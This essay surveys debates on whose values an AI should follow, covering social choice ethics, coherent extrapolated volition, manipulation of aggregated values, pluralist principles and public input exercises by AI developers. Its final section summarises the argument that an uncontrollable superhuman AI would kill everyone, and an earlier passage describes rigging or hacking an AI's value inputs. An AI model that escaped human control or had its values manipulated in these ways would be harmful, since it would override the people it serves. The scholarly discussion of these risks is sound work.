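The military triage program In the Moment gives each copy of its software the priorities of one medic. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude has no single person to copy, because millions of people use the same model. They include doctors who may ask it which patient to treat first and officials who may ask it to draft rules for the next epidemic. Some researchers have proposed that a very powerful or widely used AI should follow the values of society as a whole, so that its engineers' opinions count for no more than anyone else's.

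### Following society

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this proposal still requires designers to make moral choices. Society holds no single set of values, and the result depends on how people's views are combined. Before the system learns anything, its designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the system or to a vote, because the answer would depend on how they had set up the process. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to let them in.

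People give three reasons for following society's values. The first is fairness, the idea behind the all-affected principle. This is a weaker reason than it seems, since consulting people reduces how much designers impose on them but can't eliminate it. The second is that engineers would rather leave ethics to others, which fails because they still have three moral choices to make. The third is that a crowd may judge better than one person. Baum points out that this argument is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from outside the crowd.

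Baum uses self-driving cars to illustrate standing, or whose values count. One study found that a car's energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on its programming. A car that learns to drive from its passengers will tend to save them time, while the people who live with its pollution have no say. Designers also have to decide whether to count the values of children (about a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote), violent criminals, future generations and animals. Children who are left out may still have their interests considered, because parents care about their welfare, but people usually care much less about those who will live long after them.

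The choice of measurement can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rates ranged from −6 percent to infinity, and much of the difference seems to come from the researchers' methods. Suppose a health ministry can prevent one death now or 100 deaths in an epidemic 50 years away. At a discount rate of *r*, the later deaths count as 100 / (1 + *r*)⁵⁰. That is about 23 deaths at 3 percent, less than one at 10 percent, and about 2,200 at −6 percent. An AI could therefore build up the reserve of vaccines or spend the money today, depending on which study it learned its rate from.

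The way a system combines people's views affects whose views count most. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have prevented that, but it also lets a majority override a minority. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If two of them disagree, the system has to treat both views as infinitely strong, so its designers must decide in advance how it handles the conflict.

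### What humanity would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a much more ambitious way of following society, meant for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his request but not his wish. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and then to act where those wishes agree.

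In Baum's terms, everyone now alive has standing, and measurement is a prediction about each person's mind. Aggregation accounts for the strength and consistency of each wish. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. If each person in the majority had a preference of strength 1 and each person in the minority had one of strength 7, the minority would win 70 to 60. He offered no such scale, but the AI would need one. Such a scale might favor fanatics over people who stand to lose more but feel it less intensely, unless fanaticism fades on reflection, as he hoped.

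Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That is sensible caution about an AI remaking the world, but in an emergency, doing nothing can kill more people than acting. At Birds Point, an AI that was slow to approve breaching the levee would have left it standing while the river rose around Cairo. Yudkowsky had doubts about this rule before he finished the essay, because it might make the programmers' first design too hard to change. He meant the whole scheme as a first step through which humanity could choose a different arrangement, including who counts, for example by extending citizenship to chimpanzees.

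Yudkowsky's argument for including everyone resembles the veil of ignorance. He imagines advising terrorists who are building such an AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He can't expect them to follow his values, so he would tell them to consult all of humanity, and he thinks they would give him the same advice. He wrote that AI programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone ..."

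Yudkowsky saw the main objection: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He answered that humanity could correct the programmers' mistakes in later rounds. But the people on the first list of members would make those corrections, so chimpanzees would depend on human goodwill, as American women had depended on men's. Infants are a harder case. Yudkowsky feared that extrapolating a six-month-old's wishes alone might not lead to a human adult, so he preferred to rely on the wishes of humanity as a whole.

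Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. For example, the philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people start out believing that. Designers would also have to choose between predicting what each person would conclude alone and predicting what people would conclude together. Yudkowsky favored the second because he thought company makes people nicer, while Baum notes that groups also produce conformity and favoritism toward their own members.

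For life-and-death trade-offs, the greatest difficulty is that nobody could check the answer. A woman who was refused a ventilator could hardly be expected to accept that a wiser version of herself would have agreed with the decision. Yudkowsky held that a person should not override a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he thought an AI could need different precautions. He considered using a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could veto everyone else's values, and somebody would have to decide who was broad-minded enough for the role.

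### Rigging the result

Each of the three choices can also be manipulated. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) describes how designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander voting districts. They could also choose a method because it gives the answer they want, which would be hard to detect if many ethicists would defend that method. For example, a company that preferred to save the most life-years could survey the general public, rather than disabled people, about disability, and cite the health agencies that do the same.

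Outsiders can change whose values an AI follows without changing its design. They can hack the system, campaign to change people's minds, stop rivals from taking part or, at worst, kill them. Baum imagines that one country builds a very powerful AI and instructs it to follow the values of everyone alive. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, then kills the first country's population, and the AI adopts the attackers' values. Past killings have a similar effect. Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, and they would make up a much larger share of the Americas today if genocide had not killed so many of them. An AI that counts only the living treats the population left after such killings as a fair starting point.

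Designers could remove some of the incentive by fixing the list of people before they build the system and recording those people's values, so that killing someone would not erase their vote. The list would still leave out anyone killed earlier, and the values of people born later would still depend on those on the list. Coherent extrapolated volition might be less affected by loaded questions than a survey, since it doesn't rely only on people's immediate answers, but Baum's second country could defeat it too.

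Changing people's values is not always wrong. Baum counts teaching ethics as a good form of influence, and the campaign for women's suffrage as a good change to standing, or whose values count. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they can't take it from society's combined values because the influence changes those values.

### Combining theories and combining people

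K. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, add that "aggregation" can mean combining moral considerations, such as a patient's chance of survival and the years she would gain, as well as people's views. A system that is unsure which moral theory is right also has to combine theories. It can give each theory *v* a probability Pr(*v*) and choose the option *a* with the highest total of Pr(*v*) × *v*(*a*) across the theories, where *v*(*a*) is how good that option is according to the theory.

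Suppose a ventilator could save either two 75-year-olds, with 20 years left between them, or one 25-year-old with 55 years left. The software assigns a 50 percent probability to the theory that it should save the most lives and 50 percent to the theory that it should save the most life-years. It can't combine the two without an exchange rate between lives and years. If one life counts as much as 40 years, saving the older patients is better by 40 years under the first theory and worse by 35 under the second, so the software chooses them. If one life counts as 20 years, saving them is better by 20 under the first theory and worse by 35 under the second, so it chooses the younger patient.

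Developers can't avoid this by asking the public. If 60 percent of people prefer counting years of life to counting lives, it doesn't follow that counting years has a 60 percent chance of being right. A poll measures what people think, and each of them has already weighed lives against years somehow, perhaps without noticing. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's views moves the moral reasoning elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see. That is a good argument for recording people's reasons along with their votes, as the Maryland forums on ventilators did.

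They also argue that some decisions should not go to the group. A person who objects to nudity could have a phone that blocks nude images even if most people don't mind them. In shared systems such as triage tools, they suggest that a doctor or an elected representative might have the right to block a decision. This follows an idea of the economist Amartya Sen. He also proved that guaranteeing people such private powers can conflict with other reasonable conditions on group choice, even that an option everyone prefers should win. In triage, the doctor's veto also affects the next patient in line, so the case for it has to rest more on the doctor's knowledge than on anyone's private freedom.

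### Principles that people can share

Even if no method of adding up values is neutral, people might still agree on principles for different reasons. Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), arguing that the right task is to find principles that people who regard one another as free and equal could accept, rather than the true moral theory. Even someone who found the true theory could not persuade everybody else, because reasonable people disagree about what matters, and building it into powerful machines anyway would mean dominating the people who reject it.

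Gabriel suggests three ways of finding such principles. One is to look for what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a principle for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they think rights promote welfare, and defenders have found grounds for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gabriel is more cautious about the ethics codes that companies and governments have written for AI. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the largest share came from private companies, few came from Africa or South America, and the same words meant different things in different codes.

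Consensus also tends to weaken when resources are scarce. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but rule out only some actions, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. When one hospital bed is left, two patients can have the same right to it, and human rights don't determine whether to save the most lives or the most years of life.

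Gabriel's second way is the veil of ignorance, behind which people would probably want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control. He suggests, more tentatively, that they might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off. The third way is to add up people's views or let them discuss and vote on principles. He prefers discussion and voting because rules that people have actually endorsed have a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot give them. He admits that deciding who votes, and how, leads back to the paradoxes of social choice. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices as normal.

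Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, including Gabriel, tested the veil in five studies with about 2,500 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Participants joined a group that gathered wood from fields, some with many trees and others with few, and chose how an AI assistant should help. It could raise the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping those with the best fields, or it could help those with the worst. People who did not yet know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew. They also explained their choice more often in terms of fairness, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position. Participants' politics and attitudes to risk did not explain the difference well.

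In the ventilator experiment by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the veil increased support for the younger patient, who had more years to gain. The two results are consistent if participants saw the younger patient as worse off because that patient had lived fewer years. A harvest can be shared or made up next season, so the game is weak evidence about how people would want an AI to divide ventilators. Its strongest result is that people often kept to a principle even when it turned out to disadvantage them.

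### Asking the public

Developers have begun to ask the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own rules, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Researchers trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic later adopted a principle on disability rights from the exercise for its Claude 3 models.

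In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to contested requests. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the document and left others as they were.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which OpenAI helped to fund, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman looked for the values people judged wisest more than the most popular ones. Using a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, they had 500 Americans discuss with a chatbot how ChatGPT should answer a few hard questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot helped each participant describe the value behind their advice. Other participants then judged whether someone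 who moved from one value to another had become wiser about that situation. Values from people with direct experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labeled these people experts beforehand.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they were asked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | To propose general rules and vote on them | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
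| OpenAI's public input | More than 1,000 people in several countries | To rank answers to contested requests | Parts of the Model Spec |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 Americans | Which values are wiser in a given situation | No model, but a map of values for training one |

None of these exercises focused on life-and-death trade-offs. A rule that a chatbot should be impartial doesn't settle whether impartiality means holding a lottery or saving the most people. Moral Graph Elicitation looks the most promising for such choices, because it uses particular situations and allows participants' experience to carry weight. Researchers could put the choice between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years to a sample that includes dialysis patients, intensive care nurses and disabled people, and see whose values the others judge wiser. They would need to watch for the influence of sympathy.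 Participants may reasonably defer to a patient about what an illness is like, but then also defer to that patient about how to rank other patients, which is less reasonable.

The companies chose the participants and questions for their own exercises and decided which results to use. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also rank whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from users. A patient whose doctor consults the model has no place in that order. Her interests may still count, because OpenAI's rules tell the model to avoid harming third parties, and the business or the doctor may take her into account.

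### Whether it is too early to ask

Whose values should shape a powerful AI may not matter if nobody can control what it will do. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "At present, this question is moot." It argues that developers cannot give an AI any chosen goals, that an AI far more capable than people would therefore kill everyone, and that almost nobody's values favor that outcome. Governments could ban such an AI without agreeing on whose values it should have. Debating what to do with it also makes it look like a prize, which might tempt countries to race for it. In 2004, Yudkowsky compared such debates to planning the party after a revolution that nobody had yet won.

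If the premise is right, the order of priorities follows, and no survey of the public's values would help. But Gabriel questions the assumption, which he calls the "simple thesis," that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in any values later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, fits moral theories based on maximizing something, such as total well-being. Rights that nobody may override for a greater total are harder to express as something to maximize. Engineers who postpone the question of values may therefore find that their methods already favor saving the most lives over, say, a disabled patient's right to equal treatment.

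*Aligned to whom?* recommends extrapolating the wishes of all living humans, because that is the obvious option for people who disagree to settle on, and it warns against any plan that lets the winner take everything. Plans that exclude people are dangerous even now, since a country that expects a rival's AI to ignore its people has more reason to race or attack. Governments could promise to include everyone before they settle how to measure or combine people's wishes.

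The claim that nobody can choose an AI's values is also about systems much more powerful than today's. Developers have partial control over current models, as the study of emergency triage cases showed. A hospital that uses a current model has to decide whether it can accept the model's priorities, even if researchers never learn to set the goals of a superintelligence.
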